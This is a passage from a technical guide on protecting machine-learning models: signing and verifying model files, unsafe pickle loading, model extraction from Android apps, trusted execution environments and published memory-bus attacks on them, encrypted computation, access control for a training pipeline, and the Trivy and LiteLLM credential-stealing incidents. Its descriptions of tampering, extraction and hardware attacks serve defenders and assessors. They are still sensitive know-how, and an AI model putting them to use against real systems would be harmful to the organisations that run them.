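Signing starts with a hash, a short value computed from a file. The SHA-256 method reduces a file of any size to 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A hash stored in the same folder as the model offers little protection, because an attacker who replaces the model can replace the hash too. But the attacker can't produce a valid signature for the new hash without the private key.

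A model usually consists of several files, and the signature should cover all of them. In the example, this includes the feature extractor's settings and the threshold τ. If an attacker raises τ to 1, the classifier will never flag anything, even though its weights are intact.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OMS puts one signature on a manifest of all the files, in which each entry pairs a file's path with its hash (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). The signature is a separate file, so it works with any model format.

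To verify a model, a program checks the signature on the manifest, computes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the hash in the manifest. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), the signature is valid only if every component matches. The program must also check who signed the model, because an attacker can create a valid signature for a malicious model with their own key.

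OMS accepts company certificates, plain keys and Sigstore. Sigstore issues short-lived certificates tied to a login, so there is no long-term signing key to steal. In the SolarWinds attack, the attackers inserted their code before the company signed its software, so better protection for the signing key would not have stopped them, although CoSAI cites the attack as an example of what can happen when signing keys leak.

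The same limit applies to models. If poisoned labels have corrupted the classifier, the training system will still sign it, and the signature will be valid. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. Even signing at the end of training may be too late. In a July interview on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, from which the training job then restarted. Signing the checkpoints would have made this sabotage harder.

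An attacker might also want to reinstall last year's classifier, which still has a valid signature but misses newer malware. The service therefore needs a trusted record of which release it should be running.

Adoption is furthest along among publishers. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac says that on Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, the upload software creates a signature and Kaggle's servers verify it. The OMS software reached version 1.0 in April 2025, and version 1.1 added support for hardware security keys around October. Version 2 is meant to combine a model's signature with other signed claims, such as test results or the model it derives from. Each claim now needs its own file, and a model with a long history could have dozens. One proposal puts each claim on its own line in a single file, but Maruseac points out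 that someone could then delete a line.

Users have less help. In July 2026, Maruseac still described automatic checks in PyTorch and JAX, two common machine-learning frameworks, as a possible future feature. The organisation in the example therefore has to add the check to its own model service.

### Model files that run code

Some model files can run malicious code on the computer that loads them. Pickle, a format built into Python, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include importing almost any function and calling it with chosen arguments. An attacker can use this to download and start a program while the service is loading the file, before the model has scored anything. The service must therefore check the file's signature before loading it.

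The safetensors format stores only data, so the file contains no instructions for the loader to execute. A short header gives the name, type, shape and position of each array of numbers, and the numbers follow. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous. The format doesn't cover any Python code that comes with the model, so the organisation has to review that code separately.

Safetensors suits neural networks, but many malware classifiers are collections of decision trees, which Python programmers often save with pickle. Those models need another data-only format, such as the text files some tree libraries can write. Recent versions of PyTorch refuse most pickle instructions by default, but older code and other libraries may still run them.

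CoSAI gives a ban on pickle as an example of a rule an organisation might enforce in addition to checking signatures. NSA advises inspecting imported models in a separate, secure environment, using approved scanners where they exist. A scanner can look for suspicious instructions in a pickle file, but it can't do the same for the weights because, according to Maruseac, nobody can tell from the numbers whether a model is malicious.

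### What researchers recovered from mobile apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that stored machine-learning models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted, so anyone could copy them by unpacking the app.

The researchers then tried to recover encrypted models from 82 apps. They ran the apps on their own phones and watched the memory with a common tool. They got the machine-learning feature to work in 29 apps and recovered models from 18 of them. Because different apps often contain the same purchased model, the results affected 347 apps. The sample was not random, so 18 out of 29 is a poor estimate for apps in general, but the method was deliberately simple.

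In 12 of the 15 cases that the paper describes in detail, the researchers found the readable model in memory that the app was about to release. The app had decrypted the model but never erased the copy after using it. One loan app encrypted each model and then encrypted the archive containing them, but the researchers still found the models in memory. A malware detection app left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than 1,000 features that the model used. The researchers recovered the list by intercepting the decryption function. An attacker with both the model and the list could test malware against the model in private.

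Later studies show that many developers still don't encrypt their models. Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 onwards and could read 48.81% of the models in them, or 33.83% after removing duplicates. They also tried the older memory method on ten encrypted models and recovered no complete and useful model. This is weak evidence that encryption had improved, because some apps blocked the tool and others required a local bank account or phone number before the model would run. In a pilot study for *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on marking models to prove ownership, the same method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models, partly because some apps used unfamiliar decryption functions.

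A recovered model file isn't always usable, because the attacker also has to work out what the inputs and outputs mean, as Nayan and colleagues point out. This is often a small obstacle. Sun and colleagues report that more than 81% of the apps in their study contained directly usable models, which take standard inputs such as images and run on common machine-learning frameworks.

Models are harder to protect on phones than on servers because the attacker may own the phone. If the example organisation runs its classifier on a central server, an intruder has to take over that server before reading its memory. Installing the classifier on all 2,000 employee computers would put the organisation in a position much closer to that of the app developers. Protecting the model during computation requires other methods, such as trusted execution environments.

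Nayan and colleagues cite earlier work that found keys or licences inside the app package, where an attacker could extract them and decrypt the model. The same mistake can happen on a server if the data key is stored in a configuration file or in the same backup as the model. Decrypted copies can also remain in temporary folders, crash reports and caches, or as a version that an engineer converted to run faster. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SoK*, a review of AI security on phones, that protection has to cover every form in which a device stores, loads or transforms a model. They find that existing defences cover only part of this.

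A missing signature check is harder to notice, because the service works normally as long as nobody tampers with the model. If the service checks the signature only after download, an intruder can still change the file later. CoSAI recommends a second check just before loading. The safest way is to read the file into memory once, then verify and load that copy, so that swapping the file on disk between the two steps has no effect.

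### Tests for an assessor

An assessor can test much of this in a day on a copy of the system. The most useful test is to change one byte of the model file, restart the service and confirm that it rejects the model and raises an alert. The restart is necessary because a running service may keep using the unaltered copy in its memory.

The assessor should run the tampering test twice on an encrypted model. The assessor first changes a byte of the ciphertext to test the GCM tag check, then decrypts the original model, changes one byte of the weights and encrypts it again with the correct key, leaving the old signature in place. The tag is now valid, so only the signature check can catch the change. A service that passes the first test but fails the second will accept a model altered by anyone who obtains a data key.

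| What the assessor does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Removes the signature, or signs the model with an unapproved key | the service refuses to load the model |
| Changes the threshold τ in the settings file | the service refuses to load the model |
| Installs an older release with a valid signature | the service refuses unless someone has approved the return |
| Supplies a pickle file with a harmless instruction to create an empty file | the empty file never appears |
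| Connects to the model service without a client certificate | the service ends the connection |
| Replaces the master key | the encrypted model files keep the same hashes, and the service can still load them |
| Restores a backup on a computer with no access to the HSM | the models and logs stay unreadable |
| Searches disks, caches and crash reports for a sequence of bytes from the readable weights | the search finds nothing |

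The assessor can export the nonces used with each key, look for duplicates, and compare the number of encryptions with the 2³² limit. Both checks should cover a period after a machine was restored from a snapshot. The one-byte tests are worth repeating after every change to the loading software, because if an update turns off the signature check, the service will still load genuine models normally.

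## Protecting data and models while they are being processed

Encryption on disk stops protecting a model when the model service starts, because the service normally has to decrypt the weights into memory to use them. The files and log events it scores are also readable there. Anyone who controls the host's operating system or its hypervisor (the program that runs several virtual machines on one server) can read that memory. This includes the provider's administrators if the server is rented, and any intruder who has gained administrator rights. The researchers who recovered encrypted models from phone apps also relied on the models being decrypted in memory.

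A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that keeps code and data encrypted in memory and hidden from the machine's operator. The processor decrypts them only inside the chip. Vendors call this confidential computing. On servers, a TEE now usually covers a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run in it with few changes.

### How a protected machine gets the key

Suppose the example organisation moves its assistant's 131 GB language model to a rented server with a GPU. The provider stores the encrypted model, while the HSM that can unwrap its key stays on the organisation's premises. Before the HSM releases the key, the organisation needs evidence that the right software is running in a genuine TEE. Producing and checking that evidence is called attestation.

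It begins while the virtual machine starts. In a typical design, the processor hashes the first program it loads, that program hashes the next one before running it, and so on up to the model service. Each hash goes into a running value:

Mₖ = H(Mₖ₋₁ ‖ H(cₖ))

Here cₖ is the k-th component, H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing a component or the order in which components are loaded changes the final value M. The software contains no secrets at this stage, so it doesn't matter that the host can read it.

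The organisation's key-release service then sends the virtual machine a fresh random number. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and requests a report from the hardware. The report contains M, the version of the processor's security firmware, the debugging setting, the random number and a hash of the temporary public key. The hardware signs the report with an attestation key, whose certificate can be traced to Intel or AMD.

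The key-release service checks the signature and compares M with the value the organisation calculated when it built the software. It should refuse a machine with outdated firmware or with debugging switched on, since debugging can expose the memory. A wrong random number may mean someone is replaying an old report. The GPU supplies its own signed report, which needs the same checks. If everything matches, the HSM unwraps the data key and the service encrypts it with the temporary public key. Only the virtual machine has the matching private key, so the host can't decrypt the data key it passes on.

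The model also needs protection while it is being copied to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the CPU and GPU set up a secure session and use AES-GCM to encrypt the data they exchange. A separate encrypted channel carries commands, and on larger servers the GPUs also encrypt traffic between themselves. With this protection, copying to the GPU ran at about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, compared with 51.6 GB/s without it. At those speeds, loading the 131 GB model would take between 13 and 37 seconds instead of under three, but the model is loaded only when the service starts.

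A valid attestation report identifies the software and the kind of hardware, but not necessarily the machine at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can make a client check a genuine server and then encrypt its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects systems in use, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

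### What current processors leave unprotected

The main server versions are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which both protect whole virtual machines. Intel's older SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is moving to TDX. For GPUs, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on the Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell (the B200) and Rubin generations.

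Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on memory from the protection they promise. AMD also excludes many side channels, which leak information through timing and other observable behaviour. When researchers released a toolkit for measuring such leaks, AMD's *SNPeek* classed every technique in the toolkit as known and out of scope, though it pointed to two features of the newer Zen 5 processors.

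NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on a CPU TEE to isolate its memory and verify its code, according to Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending the most valuable models against states. An attacker who defeats TDX or SEV-SNP may therefore reach the model on the GPU as well. Outsiders can't easily check NVIDIA's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs it from incomplete public information, because only the kernel module was open source, and its account of some components is speculative.

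None of these products protects a model from the software inside the TEE. If a malicious file exploits a bug in the feature extractor, the attacker can run code in the same protected virtual machine as the classifier and read its weights. The TEE also doesn't stop evasive files or poisoned labels, and the host can still switch the virtual machine off.

Attacks published in 2026 show that an attacker who controls the host's software can sometimes get into a protected virtual machine, which SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one such attack from September. AMD's processor keeps a table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and a separate security processor sets up this table. The attacker redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device under their control. The security processor's start-up checks pass, but the real table never gets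 its protections, and a malicious hypervisor can then read and change the virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation reports. In *SKYFALL*, privileged software recovers data from a protected virtual machine through traces left in the processor's cache, a flaw to which AMD assigned the identifier CVE-2026-40671. A customer can't inspect the provider's firmware directly, so the version check during attestation matters as much as the check on M.

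### What it costs to run a language model

Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on B200 GPUs with and without protection, using Intel TDX on the CPU. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one H100 on Google's cloud. Tokens in the table are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

| Hardware | Model | Load | Fall in throughput |
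|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 new requests a second | 15.0% |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 new requests a second | 17.5% |
| 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| 1 B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | under 1% |
| 4 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | 1.5% |
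| 8 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | the same | about 3% |
| 8 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | 14.4% |

Wang and colleagues give the H100 gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, protected speed, whereas the table divides by normal speed. They also found that the wait for the first token rose by 22% and 28%. That wait ran to several minutes, but most of it was probably time in the queue, because they were sending requests several times faster than the server completed them in their other test. They advise reserving 15–25% more capacity and then measuring the real workload.

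The software matters about as much as the hardware. A 2024 study of the H100, which Wang and colleagues cite, identified transfers between the CPU and GPU as an important source of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid report that a command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. One 9-billion-weight model needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation, and protection lengthened the step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Sending the commands as one prepared bundle removes most of the added time. The 34–39% loss has a related cause. The standard software had to wait for each token to be copied back from the GPU before starting the next step, and a patch moves that copying into the background.

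With several GPUs, the remaining overhead comes mainly from encrypting the traffic between them while the model processes its input. This is a disadvantage for an assistant that processes long logs and writes short summaries. In a separate test on four GPUs with 256 output tokens, the performance loss was 9% for inputs of 4,000 tokens and 14.5% for inputs of 32,000. The example's 131 GB model would fit on one B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory, and so avoid traffic between GPUs. Across ten combinations of input and output length on one patched GPU, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

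Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably gains from low figures, and they didn't measure how long attestation and start-up take. Neither study covers a small malware classifier. But at a million events a day, the classifier has an average of 86 milliseconds per event, so even a 20% slowdown would rarely matter.

### Attacks through the memory bus

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The board can observe or alter the signals on the memory bus, which connects the memory to the processor.

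Much of the weakness comes from server processors encrypting memory deterministically, using the address. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that identical data at the same address produces identical ciphertext for as long as the key stays the same. An attacker can therefore record the ciphertext of known values and recognise those values later. AES-GCM avoids this repetition by using a new nonce for each message. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted the attack by changing the encryption with every write, but it supported only 512 MB of protected memory. The deterministic method allowed Intel to raise that to 1 TB.

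The WireTap attack worked on Intel SGX servers with the older DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes. The attackers obtained a signing key that let them forge reports from enclaves that didn't exist.

The Battering RAM attack used a module costing less than €50 to redirect memory addresses, which let the attacker reach locations the processor should protect. It affected both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues at Birmingham, says attackers could gain access to the motherboard through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance.

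*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to DDR5 memory, which current servers use. The researchers built their interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000, though an attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine in its fully trusted state and used it to sign false TDX reports. They could also present a GPU report from a different computer as their own, so that workloads passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. On AMD's Zen 5, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

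Intel and AMD did not treat these attacks as flaws to repair. Intel (2025) responded to the first two by stating that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against physical attackers. It declined to issue a vulnerability identifier, but recommended an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors that helps against redirected addresses. Intel took the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). It also told the researchers that a microcode update couldn't change the encryption engine. AMD announced that it planned no mitigations, first in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and then in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

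Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" secure enclaves are meant to withstand. Manufacturers are technically right that their documents exclude it. But Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator, and for those applications the exclusion removes most of the benefit.

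*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact device, disclosed in September 2026, that runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. The device drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data that still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the researchers used it to switch a protected virtual machine into debugging mode and forge its reports. Asad and Grunseid took the security guarantees as given and describe hardware that detects replayed memory, but that hardware does not detect this attack.

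For now, the remedy is to know where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors in secure cloud buildings, or only individual processors on an approved list. Cloud attestation doesn't always show where a machine is. According to the Ritual engineer, a TDX report from Google's cloud contained no signature tying the machine to Google, and someone could run Google's published firmware at home and get a report that looked the same. Microsoft's Azure does confirm that the machine is its own, but the underlying hardware report measures Microsoft's software rather than the customer's. Intel has published a format for operators to vouch for their processors, but the tools for it weren't yet available when the engineer wrote.

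### Calculating without decrypting

Two other methods avoid trusting the host's hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets the host calculate on ciphertexts without the key. In a scheme called Paillier, multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them, and raising a ciphertext to the power w multiplies its number by w. Suppose a file has features x₁ to xₙ and a simple classifier has weights w₁ to wₙ. With E for encryption, the host can compute

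E(x₁)^w₁ × … × E(xₙ)^wₙ = E(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

and return an encrypted score that only the owner of the file can read. Most classifiers also have to multiply hidden numbers together or compare them. Newer schemes allow this, but each operation adds noise to the ciphertext, and too much noise makes it undecipherable. Removing the noise is slow. Malware classifiers built from decision trees are awkward to convert because they consist almost entirely of comparisons.

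*CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) reported a neural network that classified encrypted images of handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. It took 250 seconds to process a batch of 4,096 images on one PC, or about 16 a second. The example organisation's million events a day average about 12 a second, so a system with that throughput could keep up. But each batch would take nearly six minutes to fill and another four to process, so the first file in it would wait ten minutes for a verdict, which is far too long for an employee waiting to open an attachment. Methods and hardware have improved since then, and classifying malware from 2,568 features per file is a different kind of problem from recognising digits, so a team considering this approach should time its own model and measure the delay separately from the throughput.

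Secure multiparty computation divides the data among several servers instead. One server receives a random number r and the other receives x − r, so neither learns x alone. They can add hidden numbers without communicating. To multiply x by a hidden weight w, they use random numbers a and b that neither of them knows, together with shares of the product ab prepared in advance. They reveal only d = x − a and e = w − b, then use

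xw = ab + db + ea + de

to calculate their shares of the answer. Each multiplication that depends on an earlier one needs another exchange of messages. If a model needs 100 such exchanges and each takes 10 milliseconds, every file waits at least a second, however fast the servers are. The servers could process many files at once and still handle 12 a second. The protection fails if their operators combine their shares, so they need to be independent organisations.

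### When the extra protection is worth it

Ordinary encryption is enough when the organisation runs the server itself and trusts its administrators. A TEE would still help against an intruder who takes over the hypervisor, but the example's classifier is at least as likely to be attacked through the files it reads, and the money would be better spent on other defences.

A protected virtual machine is justified when someone else runs the host and a stolen model or leaked log would do lasting harm. On suitable hardware with patched software, it often reduces throughput by a few per cent, and a team can measure the loss before committing. The customer still has to trust the provider to guard the building, but the protection makes access harder for the provider's administrators, other intruders on the host and governments that demand the data. The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked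 on confidential computing at Google, as arguing that its purpose is to make compelled disclosure too expensive, and that trying to eliminate trust in the host altogether is a mistake. He notes, however, that a provider under a secret legal order still controls the network and firmware around the TEE.

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 AI and security leaders ranked confidential computing fourth in importance, but they were mainly concerned with frontier models, which are much more valuable to steal than one company's classifier.

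If an attacker may have physical possession of the machine, current server TEEs are not enough, so the organisation should keep the model on hardware it controls and let remote computers send files to the model. Where the data can't leave its owner unencrypted, homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation may suit a small model whose results aren't needed immediately, such as one that compares malware samples between companies overnight.

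By this rule, the example organisation would leave its classifier on its own server and put the rented assistant in a protected virtual machine. Before loading the real model, it should start that machine once with an altered program and once with debugging switched on. The HSM must not release the key in either test.

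## Deciding who and what may use or change a model

The HSM releases a model's key to any service that the access rules approve, so the encryption protects the model only as well as those rules do. In access control, authentication establishes which person or program is making a request, and authorisation then decides whether to allow it.

### Roles, permissions and sessions

Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to roles, such as "labelling analyst", and gives people roles. If an organisation instead grants each permission directly to each person, the grants soon become impossible to check. Thirty people and 40 permissions make 1,200 possible grants, and when an analyst changes teams, an administrator has to find every grant that should end.

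Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, reduced the idea to three rules. A user must have an active role to do anything, the user must be authorised for that role, and the role must be authorised for the action. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, built a formal model from four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. Two relations connect them:

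- UA ⊆ U × R records which users have which roles.
- PA ⊆ P × R records which permissions belong to which roles.

A session is one period of work by one user, who can activate some or all of their roles in it. If roles(s) is the set of active roles in session s, the session has the permissions

{p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s)}

and the system refuses everything else.

Suppose Maria is both a labelling analyst and an operator. If she activates only the analyst role while labelling files, an attacker who takes over that session can change labels but can't restart the model service. She loses this protection if she activates both roles every morning for convenience.

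Roles can also inherit permissions, so a senior analyst role needs to list only the permissions it adds to the analyst role. Sandhu and colleagues write r₁ ≥ r₂ when role r₁ has all the permissions of r₂. But inheritance can combine permissions in ways nobody intended. If a "head of security" role inherits from both the labelling analyst role and the model approver role, its holder can do both jobs.

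Separation of duties prevents this by dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it. A static rule bars anyone from holding two conflicting roles, while a dynamic rule lets someone hold both but restricts how they use them. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example of a dynamic rule, a person may start some payments and authorise others but never authorise one they started. Later RBAC standards use "dynamic" for a weaker rule, under which a user can't activate two conflicting roles in the same session. Maria could satisfy that rule by labelling files on Monday, logging out and approving the resulting model on Tuesday. A buyer who sees "dynamic separation of duties" in a product's documentation should ask which rule the product enforces.

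### Roles for the example pipeline

The example organisation needs six roles for people and two for programs.

| Role | May read | May change or start |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | incoming files and logs | data collection and the feature extractor |
| Labelling analyst | alerts and the files behind them | labels, through the labelling queue |
| Trainer | features and signed label batches | training code and candidate models |
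| Release approver | candidates, test results and a list of changed labels | the approval of a candidate |
| Operator | service status and errors | restarts, and installation of approved releases |
| Auditor | access records and role assignments | nothing |
| Model service | one approved release and the files sent for scoring | scores and new log entries |
| Language-model assistant | logs related to an alert | summaries and requests for disconnection |

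Only the labelling analyst role can change labels, and only the release approver role can approve a model. Neither role inherits from the other, and no other role inherits from both. The organisation adds a static rule that no user may be assigned both roles in UA. So no role or person can both change the labels and approve the model trained on them.

That argument covers only direct permissions. A trainer could write code that flips certain labels after loading them, without changing the label file. A data engineer could drop inconvenient files before any analyst saw them. The static rule should therefore keep trainers and data engineers out of the approver role too, and a second engineer should review their code. The person who administers the roles could bypass all these controls by taking both roles, so changes to UA and PA also need a second person's approval.

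Three people are enough to follow these rules. One person can collect and label the data, train the model and operate it, as long as a second approves the releases and a third audits them. This gives the first person a lot of power to prepare a bad model, so the approver would have to examine each release closely.

NIST extends least privilege to services, models and pipelines. It suggests giving the training pipeline, the model service and the monitoring program separate identities, each with access only to particular datasets and model files. If all three used one account, a bug in the model service could let an attacker alter training data, and the logs wouldn't show which program had made the change.

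### Two-person approval

When the weekly training job finishes, the training system computes a hash of the complete release. The trainer signs a request to install the release with that hash. The approver checks the test results and the changed labels, then signs the same hash with a different key. The installation program accepts the release only with valid signatures from two different people in the right roles. Because both signatures cover the hash, nobody can swap the model between approval and installation.

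The test results should cover each important malware family separately. Approval adds little except delay if the reviewer approves every release within a minute.

The protection also depends on an attacker having to compromise the two approvers separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1% chance per year of stealing each approver's credentials. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. Adding a 0.2% chance that a single event, such as a break-in at the build system, exposes both raises the total to about 0.21%, or 21 times as much. Keeping the two signing keys on separate hardware devices that each require a touch lowers that figure more than adding a third approver whose key is on the same server.

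### Rules that depend on time, device and data

Attribute-based access control (ABAC), which the NSA guidance prefers where feasible, allows or denies each request based on facts about the person, the data, the action and the circumstances. These can include facts that a role doesn't cover, such as whether the person is using a safe computer or has a reason to be working at three in the morning.

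Suppose the organisation grades its logs from 1 to 3, with 3 for those of the personnel and legal departments, and gives each analyst a clearance on the same scale. A rule for reading logs could be:

allow if role = labelling analyst
and the device is managed and fully updated
and clearance ≥ sensitivity
and (sensitivity < 3 or 08:00 ≤ time < 18:00)

An on-call analyst with clearance 3 could read level-2 logs at 02:00 on a company laptop. The same analyst would have to wait until 08:00 to read level-3 logs, and couldn't read any logs on a personal phone. If access depended only on roles, the organisation would need up to 12 versions of the analyst role to cover three clearances, two kinds of device and two periods of the day, and a program would have to switch people between them as the time of day changed.

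ABAC is harder to audit than RBAC. Under RBAC, an auditor can read a list to find out who may approve a release, but under ABAC the answer depends on attributes that change by the hour, so the auditor has to test the rule against many combinations. Attackers can also target the attributes. For example, an intruder who can edit the device inventory can mark their own laptop as managed. If the inventory goes down, a fail-safe rule locks out every analyst, possibly during an attack.

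The best arrangement for the example combines roles and attributes. A person's role sets the most they can do, and attributes narrow that for the few most important actions, such as copying weights or reading sensitive logs. Attackers often work at night, so the time limit needs an emergency exception that a second person approves and the auditor reviews the next day.

### Checking who is asking

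All these rules fail if an attacker can log in as someone else. Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a hardware key. Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, measured its effect among Microsoft's business customers. They took accounts with suspicious activity, had reviewers identify the compromised ones, and compared accounts with and without MFA. They estimate that MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall, and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. Dedicated apps were more effective than text messages.

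The researchers worked at Microsoft, which makes one of those apps, and organisations that turn on MFA may be more careful in other ways. Even so, such differences alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large. The figures cover mostly automated attacks across a large population, so they are less informative about an attacker who has chosen one administrator as a target.

An attacker can build a fake login page and pass the victim's one-time code to the real site within seconds. The NSA therefore asks for phishing-resistant MFA, in which the hardware key signs only for the real site's address. It also recommends separating administrators from ordinary users and giving administrators dedicated workstations for privileged work, so that the computer used to open email attachments never holds the credential for replacing a model.

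Breach surveys give some idea of how much access control matters. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 22% of breaches, excluding errors and insider misuse, began with misused credentials. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which IBM sponsored and the Ponemon Institute carried out, covered 600 organisations that had suffered breaches. Of the 13% (about 78 organisations) that reported a breach of an AI model or application, 97% said they lacked proper access controls for AI. Verizon sells security services and IBM sells security products, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. The 97% figure also has no comparison with organisations whose AI systems were not breached. If most of those lack the same controls, the figure is little evidence of what caused the breaches.

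### Identities for programs

Programs can't approve a login on a phone, so organisations often give them a fixed key in a configuration file. The key usually works from anywhere until someone revokes it. A service identity is safer when the program gets a new short-lived token each time it needs one.

In the example, the platform that starts the model service could sign a statement naming the program and the machine it runs on. The service would send this statement to an identity server, which would check it and return a token. The token would contain the service's name, the system that should accept it, the permitted action ("read release 49") and an expiry time ten minutes away. Someone who found the token in an old log couldn't use it, and someone who stole it before it expired could read one release but couldn't change anything. An attacker who stayed inside the service could keep requesting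 new tokens, so limiting what each token permits matters as much as making it expire quickly.

Many organisations run their model services on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages containers across many machines. In Kubernetes RBAC, a Role lists the actions permitted on certain kinds of object within one section of the cluster, and a RoleBinding gives that Role to a user or service account. A ClusterRoleBinding grants permissions across the whole cluster. Kubernetes RBAC has no rules that deny access, so adding a stricter binding can't correct one that grants too much access.

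Some Kubernetes permissions are broader than they look. A program that may list secrets can read their contents. A program that may create pods (groups of containers) can run one under any service account in its section of the cluster, and so use that account's permissions. A malware classifier that only answers requests usually needs no access to the Kubernetes controls, so the team can stop Kubernetes from placing an access token in its container.

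In *Take Over the Whole Cluster*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2023) studied how often add-on software gets more permissions than it needs. They analysed all 153 third-party applications from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and found that 51 had permissions an attacker could potentially exploit. An attacker who had compromised one machine could use an application's permissions, or sometimes those of two applications combined, to become administrator of the cluster. The Kubernetes services of the four largest cloud vendors were all vulnerable. The results show that a team can't rely on an add-on's default permissions, though they don't measure the share of clusters at risk, because the study counted applications rather than installations.

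### How Trivy and LiteLLM exposed credentials

Two widely used open-source tools, Trivy and LiteLLM, show what happens when programs have too many permissions. Trivy, made by Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities. Developers often run it in their build system, the automated service that tests and publishes their code. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes an organisation's requests to many language models, and it often holds the keys for all of them. An assistant like the one in the example might run behind it.

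According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system in late February 2026 and extracted a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some old ones still worked. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, adds that the team revoked the old credentials over a few days. During that time, an attacker with one valid token could have used it to steal the replacements.

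On 19 March, the attackers used a service account called aqua-bot to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags for the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. A tag is a name that developers can move from one version of the code to another, so projects that used a redirected tag received the malicious code without changing anything. The code collected cloud keys, passwords and other secrets, then ran the normal scan, so developers saw the results they expected. Aqua Security advises referring to components by the full hash of their code, which nobody can redirect.

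Aqua Security found and contained the attack about three hours after it began, but on 22 March the attackers regained access and published two more malicious images. The company reports no sign that the attackers reached its commercial product, which shares no code repositories, build systems, secrets or signing systems with the open-source project.

LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system. On 24 March, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, where they were available for about 40 minutes. These versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM says only that it believes the incident was linked to Trivy. Customers who used the official container image were not affected, because the image specified exact versions of its components.

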